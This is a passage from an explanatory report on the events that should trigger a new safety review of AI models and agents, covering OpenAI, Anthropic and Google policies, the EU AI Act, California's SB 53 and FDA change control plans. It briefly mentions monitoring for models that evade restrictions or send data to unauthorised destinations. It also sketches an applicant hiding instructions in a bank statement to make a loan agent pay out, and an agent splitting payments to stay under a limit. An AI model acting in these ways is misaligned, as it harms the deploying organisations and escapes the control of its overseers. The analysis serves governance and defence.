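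One of OpenAI's new controls applies to individual research tasks, such as a training experiment or a test. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that every task now has its own identifier in a central system called Control Room. Any task in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. Before the model produces an answer, the software that runs it checks with Control Room, which blocks the request if someone has stopped the task. If Control Room fails, no request goes through until it recovers. In November the system already covered frontier research, and OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest.

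Internal deployment greatly increases a model's access. ITHome notes that employees can let it reach more of the internet, Slack, code repositories and OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on the model's alignment and on live monitoring, especially for attempts to get around restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. External deployment brings many more users, and OpenAI has to guard against deliberate misuse as well as misaligned behaviour.

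Triggers tied to public release don't cover the months a model may spend with access to its developer's systems before any customer sees it. Stage reviews address this gap, which version 2 covered mainly for significant agents and for models at or near the Critical level. Stage reviews don't help much once a model has reached its final stage. If OpenAI adds a tool to an agent that customers already use, the model stays at the same stage, so a review of the change still depends on the older clause on deployment conditions.

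### Anthropic's 4x rule

Anthropic went in the other direction, from a numerical trigger to one that relies mostly on judgement. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, staff first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. It counted as notably more capable if either of these conditions held:

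- It performed better on automated tests in risk-relevant domains by an amount equal to 4x or more in Effective Compute.
- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation methods had accumulated.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, could also order a comprehensive assessment even if neither condition was met. Otherwise, a new or existing model needed no further testing.

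Effective Compute expresses performance in units of training compute, much like the compute-equivalent gain that Davidson and colleagues used, so better algorithms count as well as bigger training runs. In a later version of the policy, Anthropic gives the example that three times the compute and three times the algorithmic efficiency make a ninefold increase. The 4x rule was therefore partly a compute trigger and partly a test-score trigger. A developer that doubled both its compute and its algorithmic efficiency would have met it.

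Anthropic planned to track Effective Compute during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of text. This measure would have missed many later improvements, including better prompts and harnesses. The six-month condition was meant to cover those improvements. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no more precise way to measure them, and it called both measures open research questions.

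When either condition held, Anthropic aimed to finish the comprehensive assessment and decide within about a month. Staff had to identify the most likely threats and test for the skills each required. They also had to show that attackers with realistic resources could not get useful results from a version of the model without safety training. Finally, they had to forecast informally how the scores might rise before the next round of testing.

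The interval was originally three months. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that one round of tests in the first year finished three days late, and that staff used the extra time to improve their elicitation. Some tests still lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts. In October 2024 the company extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had pushed teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones. This is a drawback of calendar triggers, since a weak test held on time can give reviewers false confidence.

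### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and has no 4x rule. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly released models and some that only its employees use. Between reports, version 3.0 also required Anthropic to publish a discussion when it publicly released a model "significantly more capable" than any in the most recent Risk Report. It required one within 30 days if Anthropic found that an internally deployed model posed significant risks beyond those of the public models.

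The wording had changed by July. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, the company promises an analysis of an individual model:

- when it publicly deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than all the models for which it has already publicly analysed certain risks;
- within 30 days of determining that an internally deployed model could pose risks from serious misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of all the models it has publicly analysed for such risks.

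For public models, the relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, serious misalignment and automated research. The earlier analysis can be in a Risk Report, a System Card (the document that accompanies a model's release) or another public document.

Anthropic gives no number for "significantly", so outsiders can't try to calculate whether a trigger should have fired, as they could with the 4x rule. The trigger started a round of testing and a decision about safeguards under version 2.2, whereas under version 3.4 it requires a published analysis, and neither clause requires deployment to wait for it. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its determination, which may be some time after employees have started using the model.

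At a minimum, Anthropic treats an internal model as covered whenever it is deploying that model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. This condition depends on how people use the model, so it can apply even if nobody has noticed a rise in test scores. In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also discuss whether its decisions to use such models since the previous report still seem reasonable.

The regular Risk Reports are meant to cover upgrades that fall short of "significantly more capable", but possibly after a long delay. Each report describes the situation on a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic releases a modest upgrade the day after that date and publishes its next report six months after the current one, the upgrade could be in public use for almost seven months before a Risk Report covers it. Users would probably have a System Card before then, but Anthropic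 says it holds Risk Reports to a higher standard of thoroughness.

The company gives two main reasons for the new approach. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do, so if one company paused, the least careful developers could set the pace of development. It also found that specific lists of controls for future models were too rigid. Neither reason has much to do with the 4x rule, which determined only when to look more closely.

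### Google's two conditions

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, describes the practice of Google and its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. Google carries out a full review, which it calls a critical capability assessment, before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. There is an exception for low-risk releases, such as to a small number of trusted testers. A later version of the model needs another full review if both of these conditions hold:

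1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
2. Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its justification for treating the model's risks as acceptable.

The second condition makes Google's trigger more selective than a rule about capability alone. A model that becomes much better at translating poetry meets the first condition, but probably doesn't undermine the safety argument. A small improvement in planning cyberattacks might meet both conditions if the earlier approval relied on the model being slightly too weak to plan them. To apply the second condition, staff need a clear record of why they approved the previous version, because almost any improvement can seem compatible with a vague one.

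Google checks the first condition after post-training runs by looking at the model's origin, its size, the kinds of data it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. For the second condition, staff may run lighter versions of the tests from the full review. General benchmarks are quick, but the Frontier Model Forum has warned that a model can gain a dangerous skill in a narrow area without much change in its overall score. The lighter tests help only if staff run them even when that score has barely changed.

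The full review relies on "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds. Google sets these thresholds below the danger level so that a model triggers an alert before it could reach that level between two full reviews. After an alert, Google studies how close the model is to the danger level and draws up a response. The response may include raising the alert threshold if Google concludes that the model is still far from the danger level and the risks remain acceptable. This is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but it means that the same company sets the threshold, responds to alerts and can raise the threshold.

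For models that could help people misuse biology or hack computers, Google requires a review of deployment safeguards only before external release. For dangers related to automated AI research and misalignment, it also requires this review before high-risk internal use.

Some thresholds for AI research can be confirmed only after the fact. Google's threshold for accelerated research applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has sped up substantially as a result. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is met when a generation of model improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic looks for an observed or expected doubling in the rate of progress. A model could be speeding up work on its successor while reviewers wait for proof. OpenAI partly avoids this by also using an earlier sign, a superhuman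 research agent, and Google also tests research ability.

Other developers may have no comparable trigger. Some of the company policies that METR compared have no capability thresholds, so those policies can't tie a review to the chance of reaching one.

### Which earlier model to compare with

A rule that requires a review after a certain increase in capability also has to specify which model the increase is measured from. Suppose the rule requires a review when Effective Compute increases by 4x or more. A developer fully reviews model A, then releases two upgrades, B and C, each of which doubles Effective Compute.

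| Model | Effective Compute | Compared with the last release | Compared with the last full review |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, fully reviewed | 1 | – | – |
| B | 2 | 2x, no review | 2x, no review |
| C | 4 | 2x, no review | 4x, full review |

Measured from the last release, neither upgrade ever fires the rule. Measured from the last full review, C does. More generally, if each upgrade multiplies Effective Compute by g, then after n upgrades the increase is

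- g compared with the last release;
- gⁿ compared with the last full review.

With g = 2, ten upgrades would produce a 1,024-fold increase. The first method would require no reviews, while the second would require one after every second upgrade.

Anthropic's version 2.2 used the safer baseline because it compared each model with the last one that had undergone a comprehensive assessment, and a preliminary check did not change that baseline. The result could still depend on measurement error. If staff had estimated the two doublings at 1.9x each, the total would have been about 3.6x and the rule would not have required a new assessment, though the six-month condition would have limited the delay.

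Google also compares a new version with the last one that had a full review, so its lighter tests don't reset the baseline either. OpenAI's general test doesn't need an earlier model for comparison, because it is based on how close a deployment is to a threshold. As long as someone keeps checking, the test will eventually catch a model that many small upgrades have brought within a plausible distance of the threshold.

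Anthropic's newer wording is weaker on this point. Version 3.0 compared a new release with the models in the most recent Risk Report. Version 3.4 compares it with every model whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed, including in a System Card. If each modest upgrade comes with such an analysis, the baseline rises each time, and perhaps no single upgrade will count as significantly more capable. Little is lost if each System Card contains a serious analysis, and the next Risk Report has to cover every public model anyway.

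Anthropic has also used a fixed baseline. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Because the baseline doesn't move, small improvements can't add up to a large one without triggering a report. But once models have clearly passed the baseline, nearly every release triggers a report, so the trigger no longer helps staff decide which releases deserve the most attention.

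### How far apart reviews can be

The distance between reviews also has to fit the safety buffer. Suppose a model would become dangerous at an Effective Compute of D, and the test raises an alarm at D/b, where b is the size of the buffer. A model that just passes has an Effective Compute C slightly below D/b. If the developer tests again after growth by a factor r, then at the next test

r · C < (r/b) · D

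The model is certain to be below the dangerous level, D, at the next review only if the review interval, r, is no larger than the buffer, b. Anthropic's original 2023 policy paired a 6x buffer with a review at every 4x increase in Effective Compute, so a model that barely passed would be at about two-thirds of D by the next review. That left a factor of 1.5 for improvements that Effective Compute didn't measure.

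Most of the enhancements Davidson and colleagues surveyed had estimated gains larger than this margin, so one good enhancement in the wrong area could have used up all of it between reviews.

In practice, Anthropic couldn't establish the buffer with much confidence. It reported that it hadn't explicitly designed its tests in one domain for a 6x margin, and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It dropped the figure in October 2024, saying the science of evaluation wasn't mature enough to support a precise one. Google also builds a buffer into its alert thresholds but hasn't published a figure for it. Google says it may test more often or adjust the thresholds if progress becomes too fast for the buffer.

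### The same harness upgrade under each framework

The frameworks differ most on changes that don't alter the model's weights. For example, a developer might give a deployed agent a harness that preserves the model's earlier reasoning, as in the Astra comparison, making the agent far better at long tasks.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the new harness could count as a significant new feature, and a review would be due if the old reports no longer reasonably applied. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's, the harness would have counted among the improvements that accumulate over six months, so its review would have had a deadline, though perhaps a distant one. The clauses for individual models in version 3.4 don't mention harnesses, and the upgrade might have to wait for the next Risk Report. Google's two conditions apply to later versions of a model, and it's unclear whether the same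 weights in a new harness would count as a later version.

Developers can reasonably reply that they already test for this. OpenAI uses the best available harness in its evaluations, and Google tries to use suitable harnesses and enough computing power to represent the systems people are likely to build. The trigger matters only when the new harness is better than any the testers had, since otherwise a second review would find nothing new. A reviewer can check this with fairly little effort by rerunning the old tests in the new harness.

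### A proposed common measure

InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders, Altman and Brockman, favour perplexity, together with other evaluations, as a basis for the shared capability limits they have proposed. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N words (in practice, words and parts of words), it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th word after reading the earlier ones. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower is better, so a review would become due when a model's perplexity fell below an agreed value.

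The measure has some appeal as a trigger because it is easy to calculate, changes gradually, and can be tracked during training, well before anyone has built an agent around the model. A developer using it would probably catch large improvements in pretraining without having to wait for a dangerous ability to show up in a specialist test.

A perplexity trigger shares the main weakness of compute triggers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. It also wouldn't register a new tool or a better harness, because the surrounding software doesn't change the probabilities a model assigns to a given text. Pachocki also conceded that the values are hard to compare between laboratories. OpenAI has published figures for its own models, but they come from its internal code, and outsiders can't verify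 them.

For the first shared limit, OpenAI suggests criteria focused on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing, because it has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The next review would then depend on how well this safeguard works as well as on the model's abilities.

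## Triggers in law and in regulated products

A developer can change its own triggers, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, but not the ones set by law. Company triggers mostly depend on how capable a model has become, while legal triggers depend more on what people use a system for and whether it still meets the law's requirements.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for the general-purpose models inside them. The strictest rules for systems cover those the Act classes as high-risk. Some of these are safety components of regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. Others have a purpose listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment, creditworthiness assessment, education and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Before a company sells a high-risk system, or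 starts using one it built for itself, it must carry out a conformity assessment. The assessment checks that the system meets requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy.

Under *Article 43* of the Act, a high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", even if the company using it never passes it on to anyone else. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, sets out the definition. A change to a system already on the market or in use is substantial if the provider, the company legally responsible for the system, did not foresee or plan it in the initial assessment, and at least one of these is true:

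1. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
2. The change alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Capability isn't part of this definition, so a recruitment system that becomes much better at reading foreign diplomas needs no new assessment if it still complies and has the same purpose. A small change that makes it less accurate for older applicants could require one.

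The Act is less clear about how certain the effect on compliance has to be. Its definition covers changes that do affect compliance, but its preamble also includes changes that "may affect" it, such as a new operating system or software architecture (European Commission, *Recital 128*). A cautious provider will follow the preamble, because providers usually can't know whether a change affects compliance until they test the changed system.

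The new assessment doesn't always involve an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, indicates that biometrics is currently the only Annex III area in which outside bodies assess systems. The provider of a recruitment or lending system therefore assesses its own product again. The Commission's general guide to product rules, which CERRE uses for much of its reading of the Act, also lets companies skip tests on anything the change didn't affect.

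CERRE works through the example of a retailer that buys a system to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's staff later use it to judge existing employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews and attendance records, and add a feature that analyses video recordings. CERRE considers this likely to be a substantial modification unless the initial assessment anticipated it. It finds four smaller changes harder to classify:

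- The retailer uses the system to fill all its vacancies.
- Staff retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance across demographic groups.
- Staff lower the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one, which significantly affects the system's accuracy.

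Lowering the cut-off can change who gets an interview without anyone changing the code or the training data, so a company that reviews only technical changes would miss it. For agents, replacing the model matters most because developers release new models so often. The legal status of a replacement depends largely on what the provider wrote in the first assessment.

It can also be hard to tell when an update has been released. Providers often send a share of their users to a new version to compare it with the old one. CERRE notes that a regulator could treat such a trial as development, which is mostly exempt, or as deployment of a modified system.

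CERRE, whose series on these rules received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, wants the definition of substantial modification to exclude routine updates so that the law doesn't discourage companies from improving their systems. It also suggests that the EU's AI Office consider a periodic check on whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. Without such a check, a provider that compares each update only with the last release could miss the cumulative change.

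A customer can also trigger the rule. If the retailer makes the substantial modification, it becomes the provider of the modified system and has to carry out the new assessment, which requires information that only the vendor has. The Omnibus now lists what the vendor must supply, including technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The vendor does not have to supply any of this if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. CERRE finds no direct duty on the customer to tell the vendor about a modification, so the vendor may not know that its earlier evidence no longer applies.

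### Changes determined in advance

A provider can avoid a second assessment by planning for a change in the first one. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after release don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. According to the preamble, the provider must also have assessed the changes at that time.

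The clause fits a system that recalibrates itself on new data better than it fits most agents. An agent's weights usually stay fixed between releases, while its harness, tools and instructions change. An agent that stores lessons from earlier tasks in memory arguably continues to learn, but its provider would find it hard to describe in advance what the agent will remember. For most changes to agents, the provider therefore has to rely on the general definition, which excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned in the initial assessment.

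A provider that defines its first assessment broadly can later make many changes without a new one, but it has to test all of those possibilities at the start. A narrower definition saves work at first, but the provider may then need a new assessment for every new tool. CERRE points out that this choice also determines how much reassessment falls on the provider's customers.

### General-purpose models

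A company that takes someone else's general-purpose model and trains it further may become the provider of a new model, with its own duties to document it. In principle this depends on whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. Because that is hard to judge, the European Commission (2025) published guidelines that use training compute as a substitute. If C is the compute that went into the original model and m is the compute that went into the modification, the modifier becomes a provider when

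m > C/3

For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵ to cross the threshold. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27* explains that if the modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how many operations the original training took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other general-purpose model.

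The rule applies only to downstream companies. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), any later change the original developer makes to its own model, including fine-tuning, is part of that model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. A downstream company whose modification triggers the rule has duties only for that modification.

The one-third rule would be a very poor test of whether a model has gained important abilities. The further training that taught Toolformer to use its tools took roughly one three-hundredth of the compute that the rule requires. But the European Commission's main aim is to decide who has to comply, and its *General FAQ* presents the threshold as deliberately high, so that a modifier becomes a provider only in exceptional circumstances. The risk is that a company may substantially change what a model can do without anyone acquiring a duty to assess the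 result.

The original developer's duties after a change are set out in more detail in a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, drafted the chapter on safety and security, which covers models with systemic risk. A developer that signs it gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The developer must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The examples in the Code include:

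- a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities or affordances, for instance through further training, additional tools or more computing power while it runs;
- a material change in how people use the model or build it into other systems;
- a serious incident or near miss involving the model or a similar one;
- a development that undermines the earlier tests, or a big improvement in testing methods;
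- any of the conditions that the developer itself listed in the report as ones that would end the justification.

Of the triggers in these legal instruments, this one comes closest to being designed for agents. It covers tools and running time as well as training, and also applies when only the evidence has changed. If the developer deliberately changes the model, it must finish the new assessment and update the report before offering the changed model in the EU.

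The Code also calls for developers to update the report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They can skip an update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed, if they will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one they have already assessed.

A model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for a particular risk if it meets three conditions when compared with a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no higher, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially raise the risk. And the developer must know of no other difference, such as in its tools or safeguards,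 that could be expected to increase the risk.

A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice* describes a developer training a large model, Claude Opus, and two smaller ones, Sonnet and Haiku, at the same time. If the developer can show that Opus is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has very little extra to do for them. This puts the effort where the risk is probably greatest, but quick benchmarks may not reveal that a smaller model is stronger in some narrow area.

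### Which European duties apply now

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. The Code remains voluntary. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) explains that following the Code doesn't give a developer the legal presumption of compliance that an official European standard would.

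The Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for systems with an Annex III purpose, and until 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The new dates don't cover Article 43, which is in a different section of the Act, but there is nothing to assess for conformity until the requirements apply. For now, a substantial modification to a recruitment system doesn't force a new assessment under the Act.

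A high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date is exempt from the rules until someone makes "significant changes" to its design after that date. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company can keep selling new copies of an unchanged design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

This gives companies a reason to leave an old system alone, even when an update would make it safer. It also gives them a reason to make large changes before the deadline. A bank that adds a major feature to its lending system in November 2027 keeps the exemption, but it may lose the exemption if it waits two more months.

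Companies also have little official help in judging whether a change affects compliance. According to the Parliament's briefing, by October 2026 standards bodies had published one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers frontier models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report describes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. Goodwin's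 *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

California's *SB 53* doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires each large developer to explain in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report. A developer can choose a convenient definition but must then follow it, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own framework.

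Internal use doesn't trigger the transparency report, because a developer "deploys" a model only by making it available to someone else. But the law still requires a large developer's framework to cover the catastrophic risks of using its models internally. The developer must also send the state's emergency office a summary of its assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers modelled its final version on California's SB 53, so a large developer will probably be able to use much the same framework in both states, including the parts on substantial modifications and internal use. New York requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, instead of California's usual 15 days, and creates a dedicated office within the state's financial regulator. An incident can therefore bring a model to a regulator's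 attention even if the developer classed no change to it as substantial.

Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Their value for modified models will depend on whether auditors examine the updates a developer did not report as well as those it did, because a developer that sets its own definition of "substantial" is most likely to have made mistakes about the updates it left out.

None of these triggers makes a developer wait for permission.

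### Change control plans for medical devices

In the United States, a significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). This was an early problem for makers of AI medical software, who wanted to improve their products with new data. Congress addressed it in 2022 by creating a legal basis for predetermined change control plans. The maker submits a plan along with the device, and the FDA reviews both. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission.

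In guidance that it finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications, specific enough for the maker to test each one.
2. A protocol that sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the results that the modified device must achieve and the way the maker will release the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, including how they might affect one another.

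A change can't go ahead under the plan if it isn't included there or if it fails its tests. The device's intended use also has to stay the same.

The FDA's 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to AI/ML-Based Software as a Medical Device*, illustrates the idea with software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker plans to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more emergencies. If the retrained software achieves this in the agreed tests, it needs no further review. If the maker then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes before it begins, and wants to advertise this, the maker has to go back to the FDA because the plan did not cover prediction.

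The software in that example gained an ability that its reviewers had not assessed, and the plan correctly allowed the expected improvement and blocked the new claim. The FDA has also accepted such plans for real products. In February 2020 it authorised Caption Guidance, which helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart, along with a plan for future modifications to the software.

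A plan can still miss effects outside the device. CERRE describes a hospital in which one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery. A second uses that estimate to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to decide how readily to sound an alarm on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it on a larger group of patients, as its plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But a "high-risk" score now means something slightly different, and nobody has tested the other two systems with the new scores. The alarm system may perform worse even though its maker has changed nothing.

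### An agent gets a payment tool

When the owner of the expense agent connects it to the payment system, without any retraining, the legal triggers mostly don't fire.

| Rule | Does the payment tool trigger it? |
|---|---|
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Probably not, because reimbursing expenses is not an Annex III purpose |
| EU one-third guideline | No, because connecting a tool uses no training compute |
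| EU Code of Practice | Only if the model's developer has reason to think that the tool undermines its case on systemic risk, which is very unlikely for one customer's payments |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because the model is the same and its developer has released nothing new |
| FDA change control plans | No, because the agent is not a medical device |

The answer for the expense agent could change if it took on other work. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* reports that the Commission's draft guidelines extend to agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose. If the agent began to compile each employee's spending habits for use in promotion decisions, it might become a high-risk system without its owner intending it. CERRE considers this part of the law poorly suited to agents because it assumes that a person decides what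 a system is for.

Now suppose that the agent works for a bank, where it assesses the creditworthiness of loan applicants and recommends whom to accept, a purpose listed in Annex III. Until now, a loan officer has read each recommendation and released the money. With a payment tool, the agent can release the money itself. Its purpose is arguably the same, but the provider assessed human oversight assuming that a person would act between the recommendation and the payment. CERRE's examples of changes that can affect compliance include functions that let a system use external tools and act more autonomously. Once the rules apply, the bank would probably need a new conformity assessment, unless the provider had planned for the payment tool and assessed it from the start.

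A related EU law on the security of digital products provides a check on this conclusion. CERRE reports that the factors in the draft guidance on that law are whether an update creates new routes for attack, enables new kinds of attack, or changes the likelihood or impact of risks already identified. The payment tool does all of these. Previously, an applicant who hid instructions in a bank statement could have obtained a favourable recommendation, which the loan officer might have caught. With the tool, the same instructions could cause the money to be paid out.

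The law therefore treats the same technical change very differently depending on the agent's purpose. This is reasonable for a law meant to protect people from serious harm, since a mistaken expense payment seldom causes any. But it leaves most companies that add tools to ordinary agents to rely on their own change control.

### When nobody can list the effects

A company could borrow the device model for its agents by writing its own change control plan, but this may not work. The intensive-care monitor does one thing, and its maker can measure how often it is right. An agent with a payment tool might split a large payment into small ones to stay under a limit, or pay a supplier early because of a request in an email. Its owner can't list every effect beforehand, so a plan that approves only expected effects seems of little use.

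But the FDA's plans don't depend on a complete list of effects either. They specify the change, the tests and the acceptable results. An agent's owner can do the same and add limits on what the agent is able to do, so that even unforeseen behaviour has a bounded cost. If the payment software allows at most c euros per payment and n payments per day, and someone will notice a problem within d days, the most the agent can lose is

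L = c · n · d

With a limit of €200 per payment, 20 payments a day and a check every three days, the agent can't lose more than €12,000 between checks, however it uses the tool. The plan could let the owner raise the limit to €300 after a month without errors, and require a new review for anything higher or for payments to new recipients.

This reply is convincing for changes in access if the payment software enforces the limits, so that the agent can't remove them, and if money is a fair measure of the harm. Money isn't a fair measure if a payment to the wrong person also reveals that a colleague is receiving medical treatment.

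The reply is much weaker for a replacement model. A better model may be able to use every tool the agent already has in new ways, and tests written for the old model may not cover them. The owner can include the replacement in the plan and specify the tests it must pass, but those tests limit harm only from the behaviour they cover. Until someone can set a limit on a new model as firm as the limit on a payment, an advance plan suits changes in an agent's access better than a change of model.

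## Deciding whether a change to a deployed agent matters

When a company connects an ordinary agent to a new tool, the law usually lets the company decide whether the agent needs another review. A typical deployer, meaning an organisation that runs an agent in its own business, rents the model from a supplier and controls most of the rest, including the instructions, tools, permissions and often the harness. The deployer may face this decision every week, as its staff reword instructions or connect new data sources and the supplier releases new versions of the model.

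Another change could arrive before a full review of the last one is finished, so deployers need to screen for changes that are material. A change is material if it could make the evidence behind the existing approval no longer apply. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is material. A new colour scheme may alter hundreds of files without affecting anything the reviewers relied on, while a change to one permission setting can give the agent access to the payroll folder.

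### Approvals that lapse

The simplest method is to write down in advance which changes end an approval. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft sponsored by the non-profit MLCommons, propose a document for each deployed agent. It records a claim that the agent works reliably within limits of four kinds:

S(D) = (T, O, A⁺, A⁻, C)

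Here D is the deployment and T is how independently the agent works, on a scale from T0 to T4. O is the setting, including the use case, data, customers and jurisdiction. A⁺ and A⁻ are the kinds of action the agent may and may not take, and C is the set of controls on it, such as human approvals and spending caps.

Each profile has a validity period and a list of changes that void it or require partial retesting. Changes that would ordinarily void it include moving the agent into a new setting, adding a more consequential kind of action, removing a critical control, and changing the model or harness in a way that can alter the tested behaviour. In one example, a coding agent is allowed to read code, run tests, draft code and open pull requests (proposed changes to the code), and a person approves every merge. Its profile lasts one month or until a material change to the model, tools or controls,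 whichever comes first.

Staff can use such a list to settle clear cases quickly. It's less useful for a reworded instruction, because someone still has to judge whether the new wording can change the tested behaviour. Hsu and colleagues leave open which changes need a full new evaluation and which need only limited retesting. They don't report testing the profiles, and they plan first to find out whether two institutions would describe the same deployment in the same words.

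A profile can also become wrong without any change to the software. At level T2, a person approves every material action. If the approval log shows that reviewers accept nearly everything by reflex, Hsu and colleagues would reclassify the agent as T3. A deployer that screens only technical changes would miss this.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, non-profit or company, certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. The five levels range from the user directing all the work to the user only being able to watch and press an off-switch. The developer submits the agent with evidence that it stays at or below a given level, and the outside body runs its own tests. The certificate applies to a particular model, set of prompts, set of tools and environment. Changing any of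 these can invalidate it, and the developer must then repeat the procedure, perhaps faster if the update is minor. The paper reports no test of the scheme.

Renewing such a certificate may reveal little about a new tool. Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is designed to work without its user, and treat the range of actions its tools allow separately. An agent that asks permission before every consequential action can gain a database tool and stay at the same autonomy level. The outside body could correctly renew the certificate even though the agent can now do much more damage if its user approves the wrong request.

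A deployer also has to decide how much of a new tool's reach to count when assessing risk. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating agents in drug development, bases an agent's risk rating on what it could plausibly reach if a control failed or someone compromised it. This includes anything its credentials and network connections could give it access to, even if its normal workflow never goes there. The rating determines how deeply the deployer tests the agent and what triggers revalidation. Burugupalli and colleagues drew on 113 sources and interviews with 18 experts, and applied the framework to four workflows, such as choosing sites for a clinical trial. Whether different assessors would give the same agent the same rating is still to be tested.

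### Changes that alter what an agent may do

Lists of invalidating changes work best for changes that somebody makes on purpose. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, proposes software that also responds when the agent's surroundings change. Using a trading agent as the example, it works as follows:

1. The owner declares a ceiling on what the agent may do, such as placing orders of up to $30,000.
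2. Staff record each piece of evidence together with the conditions under which it holds, such as a normal market.
3. When something changes, the software looks up which evidence depends on it.
4. It checks whether that evidence still applies, and which claims about the agent it still supports.
5. The owner's policy converts the supported claims into the agent's effective authority, which can never exceed the ceiling.
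6. If the effective authority has changed, a version number goes up, and the software rejects any action authorised under the old number.

A change is relevant to an authorisation if it could affect the evidence, the claims it supports or the conditions for a particular action. It is "authority-material" only if the recalculation actually alters the agent's effective authority. For example:

- Someone changes the colour theme of a dashboard. No evidence depends on it, so the change isn't relevant.
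- A compliance officer withdraws clearance for one $8,000 order. That order can't go ahead, but the agent may still place other orders up to its $10,000 limit. The change is relevant but leaves the agent's authority as it was.
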